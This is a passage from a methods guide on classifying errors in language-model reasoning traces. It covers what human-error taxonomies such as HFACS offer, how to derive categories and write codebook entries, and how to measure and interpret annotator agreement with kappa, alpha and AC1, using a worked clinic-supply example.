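Violations appeared in 30.5% of fatal accidents and about 9% of non-fatal ones, the latter calculated from the published totals. The odds ratio was 4.5, with a 95% interval from 4.1 to 5.0. Skill-based errors were by far the most common category but about equally frequent in both groups (roughly 81% and 79%). Decision errors also occurred at similar rates in both groups.

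Skill-based errors differed widely in how often they occurred in fatal accidents, depending on what the pilot was doing. Only 20 of 2,038 failures to keep an aircraft on course on the ground occurred in fatal accidents, compared with 592 of 1,345 stalls and spins. The first kind of error usually happens on a runway and the second in the air. In this case, a plain description of the event was much more informative about deaths than the psychological category.

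Violations are strongly linked to fatal accidents, but this doesn't show that they caused the deaths. Pilots may break rules mainly in conditions that are dangerous anyway, such as bad weather. The raters also worked from accident narratives, so they probably knew who had died, which could have made them more likely to see a violation. Because every flight in the data ended in an accident, the study can't show how often pilots made the same errors and landed safely.

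*Evaluation of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2010), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes a limitation of its own data on 2,025 accidents. Investigators record a factor such as poor supervision only when it contributes to an accident, which is a small fraction of the times it occurs. A team that annotates only failed traces has the same limitation. It may find misread questions in half of them without learning how often models misread a question and still answer correctly.

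The choice of outcome can also change which categories look important. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Assessing the impact of human error factors on railway accident severity*, coded 105 Korean rail accidents with eight categories based partly on HFACS. Accidents with supervision failures cost about 2.5 times as much as others, and those with communication failures about 2.7 times as much, after adjusting for the other categories. Breaking safety rules had no significant link with cost. One of the rail study's many differences from the aviation study is that its costs cover damage and disruption but not deaths and injuries.

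### What carries over to language models

Several papers on models' errors use categories that resemble Reason's. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) looks at questions that models got wrong only when they reasoned before answering. The five causes it gives for these errors include "Correct Reasoning, Flawed Execution", which is close to a slip, and "Misapplication and Overgeneralization", which is close to a rule-based mistake.

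*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), which studies models predicting a program's output, contains perhaps the closest match to a visible slip. In one trace, the model's steps correctly arrive at the string "aaayyyaba", but its final answer is different. The paper calls this "Misreporting Final Output". An annotator can apply that label by comparing two parts of the text, without deciding what the model meant to do, so the label describes a form in Hollnagel's sense.

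Errors that take similar forms don't necessarily have similar causes. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that people and language models make errors in broadly similar proportions across seven cognitive categories. But a language model assigned those categories by examining programs that the researchers used to model each wrong answer. The finding therefore shows similar patterns of wrong answers, which people and models could produce in quite different ways.

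"Slip" and "mistake" are hard to apply to reasoning traces because both terms depend on intention. It isn't clear that a model has a plan in the sense that a person does. Even if it has one, annotators would have to infer the plan from text that may not reflect the computation behind the answer. HFACS coders had trouble with decision and skill-based errors even when the subjects were people, whose minds we understand better.

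In step 2 of the clinic trace, the model writes "Fifteen a day is 105 a week." It may have represented the six-day week correctly but used the usual seven anyway (a slip), lost track of the condition (a lapse), or applied a general rule that a week's use is seven times a day's (a mistake). Nothing else in the trace mentions the number of working days, so the surrounding steps don't help identify which error occurred.

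If step 1 had included "the clinic works six days a week", a simple misreading would be less likely, but all three possibilities would remain open. Asking the model to explain afterwards would only produce more text with the same problem.

Running the problem many times would be more useful. If the model wrote 105 in 95 of 100 attempts, the error would be systematic, as expected from a faulty rule, but if it did so in only three, the error would look more like a slip. The frequency wouldn't reveal an intention, since a model could apply a bad rule only occasionally, but a developer could act on the difference between a stable error and a rare one. The division error in step 3 is easier to interpret because the model corrects it in step 4, so it could evidently do the division.

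The category of violations partly transfers to reasoning traces. Annotators can't easily establish that a model knowingly broke a rule, but they can record that it acted against an explicit instruction in its prompt. They can't reliably distinguish routine from exceptional violations using a single trace, just as Wiegmann's raters couldn't using a single accident narrative.

The most useful part of this research for a taxonomy of traces is its separation of form, cause and surrounding conditions. Conditions correspond to HFACS's upper levels. For a model, they include the prompt's wording, the tools it could use, the documents it received, its output length limit, and whether anything checked its work. Some apparent reasoning failures come entirely from conditions, such as the correct answers that CORE-Bench's grader rejected.

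Accident investigators have to reconstruct conditions from reports and interviews, and their judgements vary. Chan and Li (2023), in *Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation safety management*, asked airline pilots to classify the causes of accidents and found that those with at least 10,000 flying hours were more inclined to blame higher levels of the organisation. Developers, by contrast, can usually copy the prompt, tools and settings from their logs. Deciding whether a condition contributed to an error still takes judgement, but developers can check their judgement by changing the condition and running the task again.

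For the clinic trace, the three kinds of information might look like this:

| Step | Visible form | Possible cause | Conditions to record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | uses seven days where the problem gives six | slip, lapse or mistake | where and how the prompt states the six-day week |
| 3 | wrong quotient, corrected in step 4 | probably a slip | whether the model had a calculator |
| 5 | states a shelf life that isn't in the problem | false belief, correct recall or guess | whether the model had access to product information |

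Annotators should always record the form of each error, which they can check against the text. The cause is better as an optional field, where annotators can enter "unknown" and note any evidence from outside the trace, such as repeated runs.

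## Deriving categories from traces and writing the codebook

A team can borrow categories from mathematics annotation, hallucination research or human error research, or it can derive new ones by reading traces. Borrowing saves a lot of reading and allows comparison with published counts where the definitions match. Derived categories are more likely to fit a particular model's errors. The table shows what a team would get by borrowing from each field. Its upper agreement figure for hallucination research comes from an audit of 120 examples for *HIVE* (2026), a hallucination detector. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.88 on whether an answer was correct and 0.80 on the type of hallucination.

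| | Mathematics annotation | Hallucination research | Human error research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question for the annotator | Is this step valid, and does it help? | Does the evidence support this statement? | What kind of failure was this, and what made it likely? |
| Evidence needed | the problem and a way to check the working | the source document or a reliable reference | the person's intention and an account of the circumstances |
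| Agreement on error type | kappa 0.70 to 0.91 (Liang and colleagues) | kappa 0.39 (Pagnoni and colleagues) to 0.80 (*HIVE*) | alpha 0.67 after a two-day course (Ergai), about 35% raw agreement after self-study (Olsen) |
| Main gap | outside facts, false premises, tool use | bad inferences from supported statements | causes that leave no sign in the text |

The agreement scores come from different measures and very different material, so they don't rank the traditions.

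None of the three traditions is enough on its own for the clinic trace, and simply joining their categories would create duplicate labels. The mathematics and hallucination categories both cover the mistake in step 2, but under different names.

A team can start with a borrowed list and extend it. *MathEDU* (2025), a dataset of students' worked solutions, started with categories for wrong operations or concepts, calculation errors and incomplete answers, then added one for careless errors and one for students who lacked the necessary concepts. Three experts in mathematics education reached an alpha of 0.78 with this list. They also flagged errors that fitted none of the categories, which takes little effort and gives the team candidates for new ones.

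### From notes to categories

A team derives categories from a sample of traces, and how it collects the sample affects which categories it finds. Belikova and Rykov distinguish natural errors, which occur when a model does its normal task, from semi-natural ones, which researchers provoke, for example by withholding a document the model needs. The model makes both kinds of error itself. Synthetic errors, which researchers insert, are a poor basis for a taxonomy because they only include mistakes that somebody thought of in advance.

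Provoking errors can reveal categories that rarely appear in ordinary use. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* asked four reasoning models to predict the output of 427 Python programs. Each program had five regular inputs, five edge cases (such as empty strings or very large numbers) and two invalid inputs. The OpenAI model never misread a regular input but misread 16 edge cases. Regular inputs alone would have suggested that this model didn't need a category for misreading. However, counts from a sample with so many edge cases and invalid inputs don't show how often each error occurs in normal use.

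The next stage is open coding, in which annotators describe each fault in their own words instead of choosing from a list. For *CALM Before the STORM* (2025), a paper on turning word problems into optimisation models, four graduate students read a small reasoning model's solutions to 50 problems. They worked separately and gave each flaw a short tag and a written justification. On the clinic trace, one annotator might tag step 2 "used 7 days" and another "assumed daily opening".

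The team then merges tags that describe the same thing. The four students collected all their tags in one list and grouped them into seven flaws. "Manual-calculation-error", "avoids-solver" and "solves-by-hand" went into "Premature NL Solving", where the model works the problem out in prose when it should have used a solver program. This makes sense if the remedy is always to make the model call the solver. But it puts wrong arithmetic in the same category as correct arithmetic done by hand, so you can't tell from the count how often the model miscalculates.

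The two tags for step 2 can safely be merged because both describe a conflict with the six-day week. Adding step 5 and calling the whole group "unstated assumptions" would be a mistake, because the problem contradicts the seven-day week but gives no information about shelf life.

Card sorting is one way to do this grouping. Each trace or tag goes on a card, and annotators put similar cards together and name the piles. An open sort starts with no headings, and a hybrid sort starts with a few. *"My productivity is boosted, but ..." Demystifying Users' Perception on AI Coding Assistants* (2025) applied the method to user reviews. An open sort of just 30 reviews produced 11 top-level categories, so the team switched to a hybrid sort. Starting with headings reduces this fragmentation but makes it easier to overlook an error that doesn't match any of them.

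Annotators keep revising the groups as they read. In constant comparison, they check each new error against the existing codes and the examples filed under them. Under the guidelines in *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), a study of models that read text from images, annotators refine the definitions or create a new code when an error fits several codes. One expert later grouped the codes into seven categories. The study then compared three sets of labels, one from the two human experts jointly and one each from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. All three matched on 68.2% of errors, but because the experts' labels counted as a single set, this figure doesn't measure how often two people would agree.

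Coding usually stops at saturation, when further traces no longer lead to new codes. It's easy to stop too early. If an error occurs in a share p of traces, a random sample of n traces has a (1 - p)^n chance of containing no example of it. For an error in 2% of traces, that chance is 36% with 50 traces and still 5% with 150.

A "pending" label helps annotators catch categories that the first sample missed. *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (2025) used open coding to classify what models do in their traces, rather than their errors. It drew 725 traces and built its scheme on part of that sample. Two annotators then independently applied the scheme to the remaining 425 traces, with a kappa of 0.71. An arbitrator reviewed the traces they had marked as pending and added one new category, "Style Check". That single addition suggests that the scheme was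 nearly complete for this kind of material, though it is little evidence about traces from other tasks.

### How MAST was built

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) is a well-known example of the whole process. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built it to explain why systems in which several language-model agents share a task often do little better than a single agent. Six experts worked through 150 traces and arrived at 14 failure modes in three groups:

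- Specification issues, such as repeating a step that is already complete.
- Inter-agent misalignment, such as ignoring another agent's input.
- Task verification, such as stopping before the task is finished.

The team then tested whether people could apply the definitions consistently. In each of three rounds, three annotators labelled the same five traces and discussed their disagreements, which led to changes in the definitions. Resolving the disagreements took about ten hours, or 40 minutes per trace, not counting labelling. By the final rounds, kappa reached 0.88.

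This is good evidence that three people can reach a shared understanding of 14 categories, but much weaker evidence that a newcomer could apply the categories from the written definitions alone. The annotators had helped shape those definitions and had spent hours discussing how to handle difficult cases, so they knew things that may not have made it into the document.

The sample is also small. If an annotator answers yes or no for each of the 14 modes in each of the five traces, that makes 70 decisions per round. If each annotator says yes a fifth of the time, a kappa of 0.88 means that two annotators disagreed on about three decisions, and three more disagreements would lower kappa to about 0.73. Some failure modes may have appeared at most once or twice in 15 traces, so a high overall score doesn't show that annotators agree on each mode.

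Kappa was 0.79 on systems that the team hadn't used to develop the taxonomy. This is the more useful figure for anyone who wants to use MAST, because nobody had adjusted the definitions to suit those traces. A further test would be to have people who didn't help write the codebook use it to label new traces without discussion.

### Nine categories from failed code predictions

The traces in *Demystifying Errors* are closer to ordinary reasoning traces, since each comes from one model working through one problem. Three of the paper's authors independently labelled each failed trace, recording the program statement where the reasoning first went wrong and the broader reason for the failure. Three others reviewed the labels, and the whole group then sorted the failures into nine categories with an open card sort. The counts below combine the four models' results on regular and edge-case inputs.

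| Category | What the model did | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation | got arithmetic, a type conversion or a count wrong | 670 |
| Indexing | took the wrong element or section of a list | 127 |
| Misreporting final output | worked correctly but reported a different result | 116 |
| Skipping statements | left out necessary steps and jumped ahead | 113 |
| Lack of fact verification or logic following | relied on something plausible without checking it | 99 |
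| Input misread | misread the input, its length or its constraints | 97 |
| Control flow | misjudged a condition or a loop | 89 |
| Native API misevaluation | got the result of a built-in function wrong | 55 |
| Hallucination | made up a value or a program error | 34 |

(The paper names control flow errors as the second most common kind, but by these totals they come seventh.)

The categories are specific enough to suggest repairs. The researchers took 439 computation errors, ran the correct calculation in Python, and gave each model the result along with the sound part of its earlier reasoning. Only 181 errors remained. The researchers did not compare this with simply letting the models try again, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second attempt. Even so, a developer can tell from the label "computation" that a calculator would help, which would not be clear from a broader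 label such as "reasoning error".

The boundaries between categories are less clear. In one trace, Gemini counted 96 elements in a list of 100. The study classifies this as a computation error, which has a sub-type for miscounted collections. But the study's definition of an input misread includes confusing the length of the input, so an annotator could defend either label. The group settled disagreements by consensus and published no agreement score, so it is hard to know how much the counts depend on such choices. Another team would need a codebook with a rule for choosing between the two labels.

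### What goes into a codebook entry

An entry for a category should have six parts:

- Definition: what must be true of the text for the label to apply.
- What to include: less obvious cases that belong in the category.
- What to exclude: cases that seem to belong but don't, each with the label it should get instead.
- Near misses: short examples that fail the definition because of one detail.
- Precedence rule: which category wins when two fit.
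- Required evidence: what the annotator must be able to point to.

The exclusions and near misses probably matter most, because annotators rarely disagree about typical cases. There is little direct evidence for this. The surgical reviewers agreed slightly more often after examples were added to their tool, but other things changed at the same time.

Liang and colleagues build precedence into their definitions of four categories of faulty mathematics questions. Annotators check, in order, whether the wording is clear, whether the necessary information is present, whether the conditions are consistent, and whether the result makes sense in the real world. The first failed check determines the category. For example, the rectangle problem with the impossible perimeter passes the first two checks and fails the third, so annotators label it "contradictory" without having to consider "unrealistic".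 Kappa for the four categories ranged from 0.69 to 0.88, with contradictions the lowest on both easy and hard questions, so the order of checks doesn't remove every difficulty.

### Requiring evidence for a label

Precedence rules help when two labels fit a step, but an annotator may also suspect a cause that the text doesn't establish. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) has a rule for this second problem. The study gave pairs of coding agents different features to add to the same program. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other. When the combined program failed, the agents might have coordinated badly, or one of them might have written faulty code.

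*CooperBench* requires explicit evidence from the conversation for a coordination label. If the only evidence is in the code or an error message, the default label is implementation failure. Labels for faults in the messages themselves, such as repetition or unanswered questions, require at least two exact quotes and should be omitted if the evidence is weak.

Requiring explicit evidence makes labels easier to check, since a second person can look at the quotes, but it also biases the counts. When agents misunderstand each other without showing it in their messages, the failure will look like poor programming. The rule is also hard to apply when agents are silent. In the published example of a "dependency access" failure, the evidence from the conversation is that the agents sent no messages at all. The label seems reasonable, but an annotator who took "explicit evidence" literally might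 refuse to assign it. A codebook with this kind of rule should specify whether the absence of something can count as evidence.

Khatua and colleagues also separated symptoms from causes, much as Hollnagel separated the form of an error from its origin. They defined ten symptoms for labelling at scale. Causes require more interpretation, so they read 50 failed traces by hand and attributed 42% of them to wrong expectations about the other agent's work, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication.

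*PyMETA* (2026), a dataset of students' Python code, has an even stricter standard of evidence. Annotators run the program and match its output to a fixed error message, such as "Name Error" or "Type Error". This identifies 17 of the 18 error types. The last, logic error, covers any program that runs without an error message but fails a test. Annotators would probably disagree little about these labels, but this standard puts the difficult distinctions into one large category, where a misunderstood question and a wrong formula would both be logic errors.

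The *PyMETA* procedure for finding several errors is worth copying. Annotators fix only the first error, run the program again and record the next error that appears. An annotator can do something similar with a trace on paper. If we accept the 105 from step 2 of the clinic trace, 480 / 105 still isn't 4.9, so step 3 has its own error. Step 4 would be correct if the 105 were correct, so its only error is propagated from step 2.

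The annotation form should have a field for evidence. *CUADebug* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer, has annotators record the step that caused the failure, a label, evidence from the trace, a correction and their confidence. The correction helps check the label, and an annotator who can't say what the step should have been may not have found an error. For example, the correction "should be 90 a week, because the clinic works six days" explains why step 2 isn't a calculation error.

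### One label or several, flat or in levels

Giving each step one label makes counting simple and forces annotators to use the precedence rules, but it loses information when a step has two errors. Allowing several labels keeps both errors, but annotators then disagree about how many labels to assign as well as which ones. *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025) derived four types of hallucination from 50 model-written descriptions of molecules and allowed several types per description. Agreement between two people and the labelling model on another 50 descriptions had a kappa of 0.57. The study doesn't include a single-label version for comparison, so we can't tell whether allowing several labels lowered agreement.

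*CooperBench* compromises by allowing one primary symptom and any number of secondary ones. For reasoning traces, a sensible default is one category for each new error. If a step contains two separate errors, such as a misread number and a wrong sum, it gets two entries. If one error seems to fit two categories, the annotator uses the precedence rule to choose one and can note the other as secondary. Repairs and propagated errors belong in separate fields, so that annotators don't have to choose between recording them and assigning a category.

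The other choice is between a flat list of categories and one with levels. A flat list is easier to learn and is probably better for up to about ten categories. Levels help when annotators can identify the general kind of error but not the exact one. *CUADebug* tells annotators to choose the most specific label available, so they can stop at a broad category instead of guessing. Levels also let the team report results for the broad categories if the finer ones turn out to be less reliable, as they did in Ergai's test of HFACS.

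Annotators can agree closely even with a large number of categories. The study of coding-assistant reviews had 8 categories, 16 subcategories and 55 types. The set stabilized between the fourth and sixth rounds, and agreement in the final phase was 0.98. But people writing reviews usually say what they are complaining about, whereas a model's errors normally aren't labeled. The annotators had also worked through several rounds together, as MAST's had.

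### An entry for "misread the problem"

Most sets of categories cover step 2 of the clinic trace, but they group it with different errors. Yang and colleagues count misinterpreting the problem as a conceptual error, along with misapplying formulas. *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (2024), in which experienced teachers classified the wrong step in students' solutions, has separate categories for misunderstanding the question and for a missing quantity. The six-day week could fit either one, since the model never uses the 6 and may have misunderstood the question. The entry below puts both kinds of error in one category.

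**Misread the problem**

- Definition: The step uses a number, condition or goal that conflicts with what the problem states. The label describes a conflict between two pieces of text and makes no claim about what caused it.
- Include: Wrong numbers or units copied from the problem. Conditions that the step ignores, if this makes its result false. Answers to a different question from the one asked.
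- Exclude: Information that the problem neither gives nor contradicts (use "not in the question"). Wrong results from the right numbers (use "calculation"). Later steps that rely on the misreading (mark as propagated). Problems that contradict themselves (use "accepted a faulty question").
- Required evidence: Quote the words in the problem and the words in the step that conflict. If the step gives only a result, show that the wrong reading produces exactly that result. Otherwise, use "wrong result, type unclear".
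- Precedence: This label wins over "calculation" if the arithmetic is correct under the wrong reading. It wins over "unsupported assumption" if the problem settles the matter.
- Example: The problem says "six days a week", and step 2 says "Fifteen a day is 105 a week". Fifteen times seven is 105. Correction: 90 a week.

Near misses, all variations on the same trace:

| Text | Label | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
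| "Fifteen a day for six days is 95." | calculation | the step uses the right number of days |
| "Fifteen a day is 97 a week." | wrong result, type unclear | no obvious reading of the problem gives 97 |
| "If the clinic opened every day, it would use 105 a week." | no error | the model is considering a case and doesn't claim that it applies |
| "Such vials keep for a year." | not in the question | the problem says nothing about shelf life |
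| "480 / 105 is about 4.57." | propagated | the division is correct, and the 105 comes from step 2 |

The evidence requirement is the most important part of this entry. Without it, an annotator who saw "97 a week" might guess that the model had used seven days and then miscalculated. That guess may be right, but another annotator could just as reasonably guess that it had used six. The default label leaves the cause undecided, which makes the count less informative.

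Some cases will still be difficult. Suppose the problem had said that the clinic opens "Monday to Saturday" and never mentioned six days. The conflict with 105 would remain, but an annotator would have to count the days to see it. If the problem said only that the clinic "closes for the weekend", the annotator would also have to decide whether that includes Saturday. A workable rule is to allow inferences that any reader of the problem would make and to use "unsupported assumption" for the rest. The codebook should give an example of each, since annotators won't all agree on which inferences qualify.

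## Measuring agreement and revising categories that fail

A category such as "misread the problem" can seem clear to the people who wrote it even when others disagree about which traces it fits. To check, a team needs other people to label the same traces independently and a score for how often they agree. It also needs a way to decide what to change when the score is low.

### Setting up the test

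The usual rules for such a test come from content analysis, a branch of social science in which people code texts and draw conclusions from the codes. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey by Artstein and Poesio, summarises the advice of Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the alpha score. He recommends at least three annotators, chosen by stated criteria, who work independently of one another and follow written instructions that stay fixed during the test. Long-term collaborators are a poor choice because they may agree from knowing the research well rather than from following the codebook.

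Krippendorff also wants every category to be common enough in the sample to produce at least five agreements by chance. If a category makes up 30% of the errors, two people labelling at random would both choose it 9% of the time, so 56 errors are enough. If it makes up 10%, they would both choose it 1% of the time, and the sample needs 500 errors. Few teams can label that many errors several times over. They can instead add examples of the rare categories, but then the overall score no longer describes the natural mix of errors.

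It also helps to score agreement on whether a step contains an error separately from agreement on which category the error belongs to. The second score can only include errors that both annotators marked.

### Four ways to correct for chance

The four common scores all correct for chance in the same general way, but they differ in how they estimate it.

Cohen's kappa is for two annotators. For each category, multiply the share of items that the first annotator put there by the second annotator's share, then add up the results:

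chance agreement = sum over categories of (share for annotator 1 x share for annotator 2)

Fleiss' kappa handles more annotators, as long as every item has the same number of labels. It counts the pairs of annotators who agree. If n people label an item and n_k of them choose category k, then:

agreement on the item = sum over categories of n_k(n_k - 1) / (n(n - 1))

If two of three annotators label step 2 of the clinic trace "misread" and the third labels it "calculation", agreement on that step is (2 x 1 + 1 x 0) / (3 x 2), or 1/3, because one of the three possible pairs agrees. Observed agreement is the average of these values over all items. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all the labels.

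Pooling matters when annotators use categories at different rates. If one person uses "misread" much more than the other, Cohen's kappa treats part of the resulting disagreement as expected, while a pooled measure counts all of it against the codebook. Artstein and Poesio prefer pooled measures for testing a codebook because other people may label the rest of the data. The difference is usually small. In one of their examples, with 100 utterances and two categories, Cohen's kappa is 0.348 and the pooled version for two annotators (Scott's pi) is 0.341.

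Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 - (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It allows missing labels, and it lets the team decide how much each kind of disagreement counts. For example, if annotators rate errors as minor, moderate or severe, a dispute between minor and severe can count for more than one between minor and moderate. When all disagreements count equally, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa, with a small correction for sample size. (James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, equates alpha for two annotators with Cohen's kappa, but Artstein and Poesio's derivation shows that it approaches Scott's pi.)

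Gwet's AC1 uses the kappa formula with a different estimate of chance, which *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives for K categories as:

chance agreement = (1 / (K - 1)) x sum over categories of share x (1 - share)

This can never exceed 0.5. It also falls as one category becomes dominant, whereas kappa's estimate of chance rises.

| Score | Annotators | When to use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen's kappa | two | both label every item, and the categories have no order |
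| Fleiss' kappa | three or more | every item has the same number of labels |
| Krippendorff's alpha | two or more | some labels are missing, or some disagreements are worse than others |
| Gwet's AC1 | two or more | as a second score when one category dominates |

### When most steps are correct

The choice of score matters most for the first decision, whether a step contains an error, because most steps usually don't. The table shows five cases in which two people each judge 100 steps.

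| Errors each person marks | Errors they share | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 1 | 82% | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0 | 80% | -0.11 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first two rows, the annotators agree on 90 of 100 steps. When each marks 50 errors, chance agreement is 0.5 for both kappa and AC1, so both scores are 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.80. When each marks 10, kappa's chance agreement is 0.1 x 0.1 + 0.9 x 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. AC1's chance agreement is 2 x 0.1 x 0.9 = 0.18, so AC1 is 0.72 / 0.82, or 0.88.

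Artstein and Poesio think the drop in kappa is justified, though some statisticians call it a paradox. When one category is very common, annotators can agree most of the time without being able to tell the categories apart, so their agreement on the rare category is what matters. Artstein and Poesio show that when errors and disagreements are both rare, kappa is close to the share of the errors marked by one annotator that the other also marked. In the second row that share is 5 out of 10, and kappa is 0.44.

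AC1's advantages are that it stays near the raw agreement and tends to vary less from sample to sample. But it can be high even when annotators agree no more than they would by chance, as the lower rows of the table show. Two people who marked 10 steps each at random would share about one error and get an AC1 of 0.78. If they never agreed on a single error, they would still get 0.76. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) found the same effect in simulations. When annotators ignored the material and chose each label 20% of the time, AC1 averaged 0.53 and the pooled kappa was close to 0.

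People also tend to describe AC1 values with words meant for kappa, which makes agreement sound better than it is. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. On a common scale the first is "moderate" and the second "substantial", though both come from the same diagnoses. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that this scale isn't appropriate for AC1.

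For error detection, kappa or alpha is the better main score. Readers can learn even more from how many steps each annotator marked and how many both marked.

### Several labels per step, and marked passages

If annotators can give a step several labels, the simplest approach is to treat each category as a yes-or-no question and score each one separately. Computing one overall alpha requires a distance between two sets of labels. Suppose one annotator chooses "misread" and "calculation" from a list of ten categories, and the other chooses only "misread". Hamming distance counts all ten decisions, so the two annotators agree on nine out of ten. Jaccard distance ignores the labels that neither chose, so they agree on one out of two. MASI is similar to Jaccard but adds a penalty, which is smaller when one set contains the other.

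Hamming distance makes sense if annotators consider every category for every step. If they just pick the categories that come to mind, agreement on the unused ones means little, and Jaccard or MASI is a better choice.

Menzner and Leidner give an example with three annotators, four sentences from news articles and 31 types of bias. Raw agreement across all the decisions is 0.91, mostly because the annotators left most types unselected. The pooled kappa is 0.23 and AC1 is 0.90. The annotators selected so few labels that AC1 would have been at least 0.83 however those labels were distributed. Twenty of the types were never used, and removing them leaves kappa unchanged but lowers AC1 to 0.65. A team that used AC1 could therefore raise its score by adding categories that annotators never use.

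Marked passages are a different problem, because there is no fixed list of items to agree on. James describes the usual solution, pairwise F1, which treats one annotator's passages as predictions of the other's:

F1 = 2 x matching passages / (passages marked by A + passages marked by B)

If A marks 10 passages, B marks 12 and 8 match, F1 is 16 / 22, or 0.73. F1 doesn't correct for chance, but it doesn't require anyone to count the passages that nobody marked. If one person marks "105 a week" and another marks the whole sentence, exact matching counts no match even though they found the same error. A team can count overlapping passages as matches instead, as long as it reports this. A score called gamma aligns the two sets of passages and corrects for chance while allowing for differences in position and label, but it is harder to compute and interpret. Most teams can avoid the problem of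 matching passages by dividing the trace into steps before annotation starts.

### Where 0.67 and 0.8 come from

Many papers treat 0.8 as good agreement and 0.67 as the lowest tolerable score. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the higher figure to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook, where he remarked that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when their reliability was below 0.8. An influential 1996 paper by Carletta then brought both figures into computational linguistics. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff had been very cautious about 0.67, and he later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

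Medical researchers often use a more lenient scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* presents it alongside Altman's version and notes that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the ratings. A kappa of 0.65 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale and "good" on Altman's. It meets the threshold of more than 0.6 in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), but under Krippendorff's 1980 rule it is too low even for tentative conclusions.

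Reidsma and Carletta also tested whether a kappa of 0.8 makes labels safe for training models. They simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels, added two kinds of annotator error, and trained a small neural network on the resulting labels. Random errors had little effect on what the network learned, even at low kappas. Its real accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy because some of its correct answers didn't match the faulty test labels.

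When the simulated annotators overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and the test counted this as correct, so measured accuracy was too high. This began at a kappa of about 0.55 when the label was easy to predict from the input, but it could happen above 0.8 when the link between input and label was weak.

The simulation used only one input feature and five labels, so its exact figures won't carry over to reasoning traces, but the problem is realistic. If an annotator labels every unclear step "invalid inference", a step-scoring model trained on those labels could learn to do the same, and no cutoff for kappa would reveal this.

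### An example with three categories

Suppose annotators A and B have both marked the same 100 errors, and each has put every error in one of three categories:

| | B: misread | B: invalid inference | B: calculation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: misread | 18 | 10 | 2 | 30 |
| A: invalid inference | 10 | 28 | 2 | 40 |
| A: calculation | 2 | 2 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |

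The annotators agree on 18 + 28 + 26 = 72 of the 100 errors. Chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.34, so kappa is (0.72 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.58. AC1 is also 0.58 because no category dominates.

Another 100 errors would give a somewhat different result. A rough standard error for kappa is:

standard error = square root of (observed x (1 - observed) / number of errors) / (1 - chance)

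The standard error of kappa here is 0.068, so the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) is 0.44 to 0.71. With 30 errors in the same proportions, the interval would be 0.33 to 0.82, which runs from "fair" to "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale. To narrow the interval to 0.05 either way, the annotators would need to label about 700 errors.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow for reasoning traces, because the formula assumes that errors are independent. Several errors from one trace often raise the same difficulty. A safer method is to draw whole traces at random, with replacement, recompute kappa, and repeat this a few thousand times to see how much it varies. (This is called bootstrapping.)

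Merging "misread" and "invalid inference" raises agreement to 0.92 and chance agreement to 0.58, so kappa rises to 0.34 / 0.42, or 0.81, with an interval of 0.68 to 0.94. But the team can then no longer tell these errors apart. If models often misread questions, a developer might try having them restate the conditions before they start, but that wouldn't do much for bad inferences from conditions the model had read correctly.

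Merging two categories helps only if annotators have trouble telling them apart. Combining "invalid inference" with "calculation" raises raw agreement from 72% to 76% but lowers kappa to 0.43, because it removes a distinction the annotators made well and leaves in place the one they struggled with.

There are less honest ways to raise the score. If the team used alpha and counted a dispute between "misread" and "invalid inference" as half a disagreement, alpha would rise from 0.58 to 0.67, just reaching the customary minimum. This may be reasonable if the two categories are close, but the team should decide it before seeing the labels. Or suppose the 100 errors came from 1,000 steps and both annotators marked the other 900 as "no error". Counting "no error" as a fourth category would give a kappa of 0.85, although the annotators would be no better at telling the three kinds of error apart.

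### Finding out why annotators disagree

The first step is to find which categories have low agreement. Treating each category as a yes-or-no question gives a kappa of 0.43 for "misread", 0.50 for "invalid inference" and 0.81 for "calculation". The overall kappa of 0.58 is a weighted average of these three. Menzner and Leidner prove that a pooled kappa is always a weighted average of the category kappas, with the least weight on categories that are very rare or very common. A rare category could therefore have very low agreement without much effect on the overall kappa.

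The next step is to check which pairs of categories annotators confuse. In the example, 20 of the 28 disagreements are between "misread" and "invalid inference". Kappa is 0.38 on the 66 errors that both annotators put in either of these two categories.

The direction of the disagreements also matters. A chose "misread" where B chose "invalid inference" 10 times, and the reverse happened 10 times. This even split suggests that neither annotator has a settled rule. If A had chosen "misread" in all 20 cases, Cohen's kappa would have been 0.59 or slightly higher, but the problem would have been different. A and B would each have been applying their own consistent rule, and the team could probably have fixed the disagreement by choosing one of the two rules.

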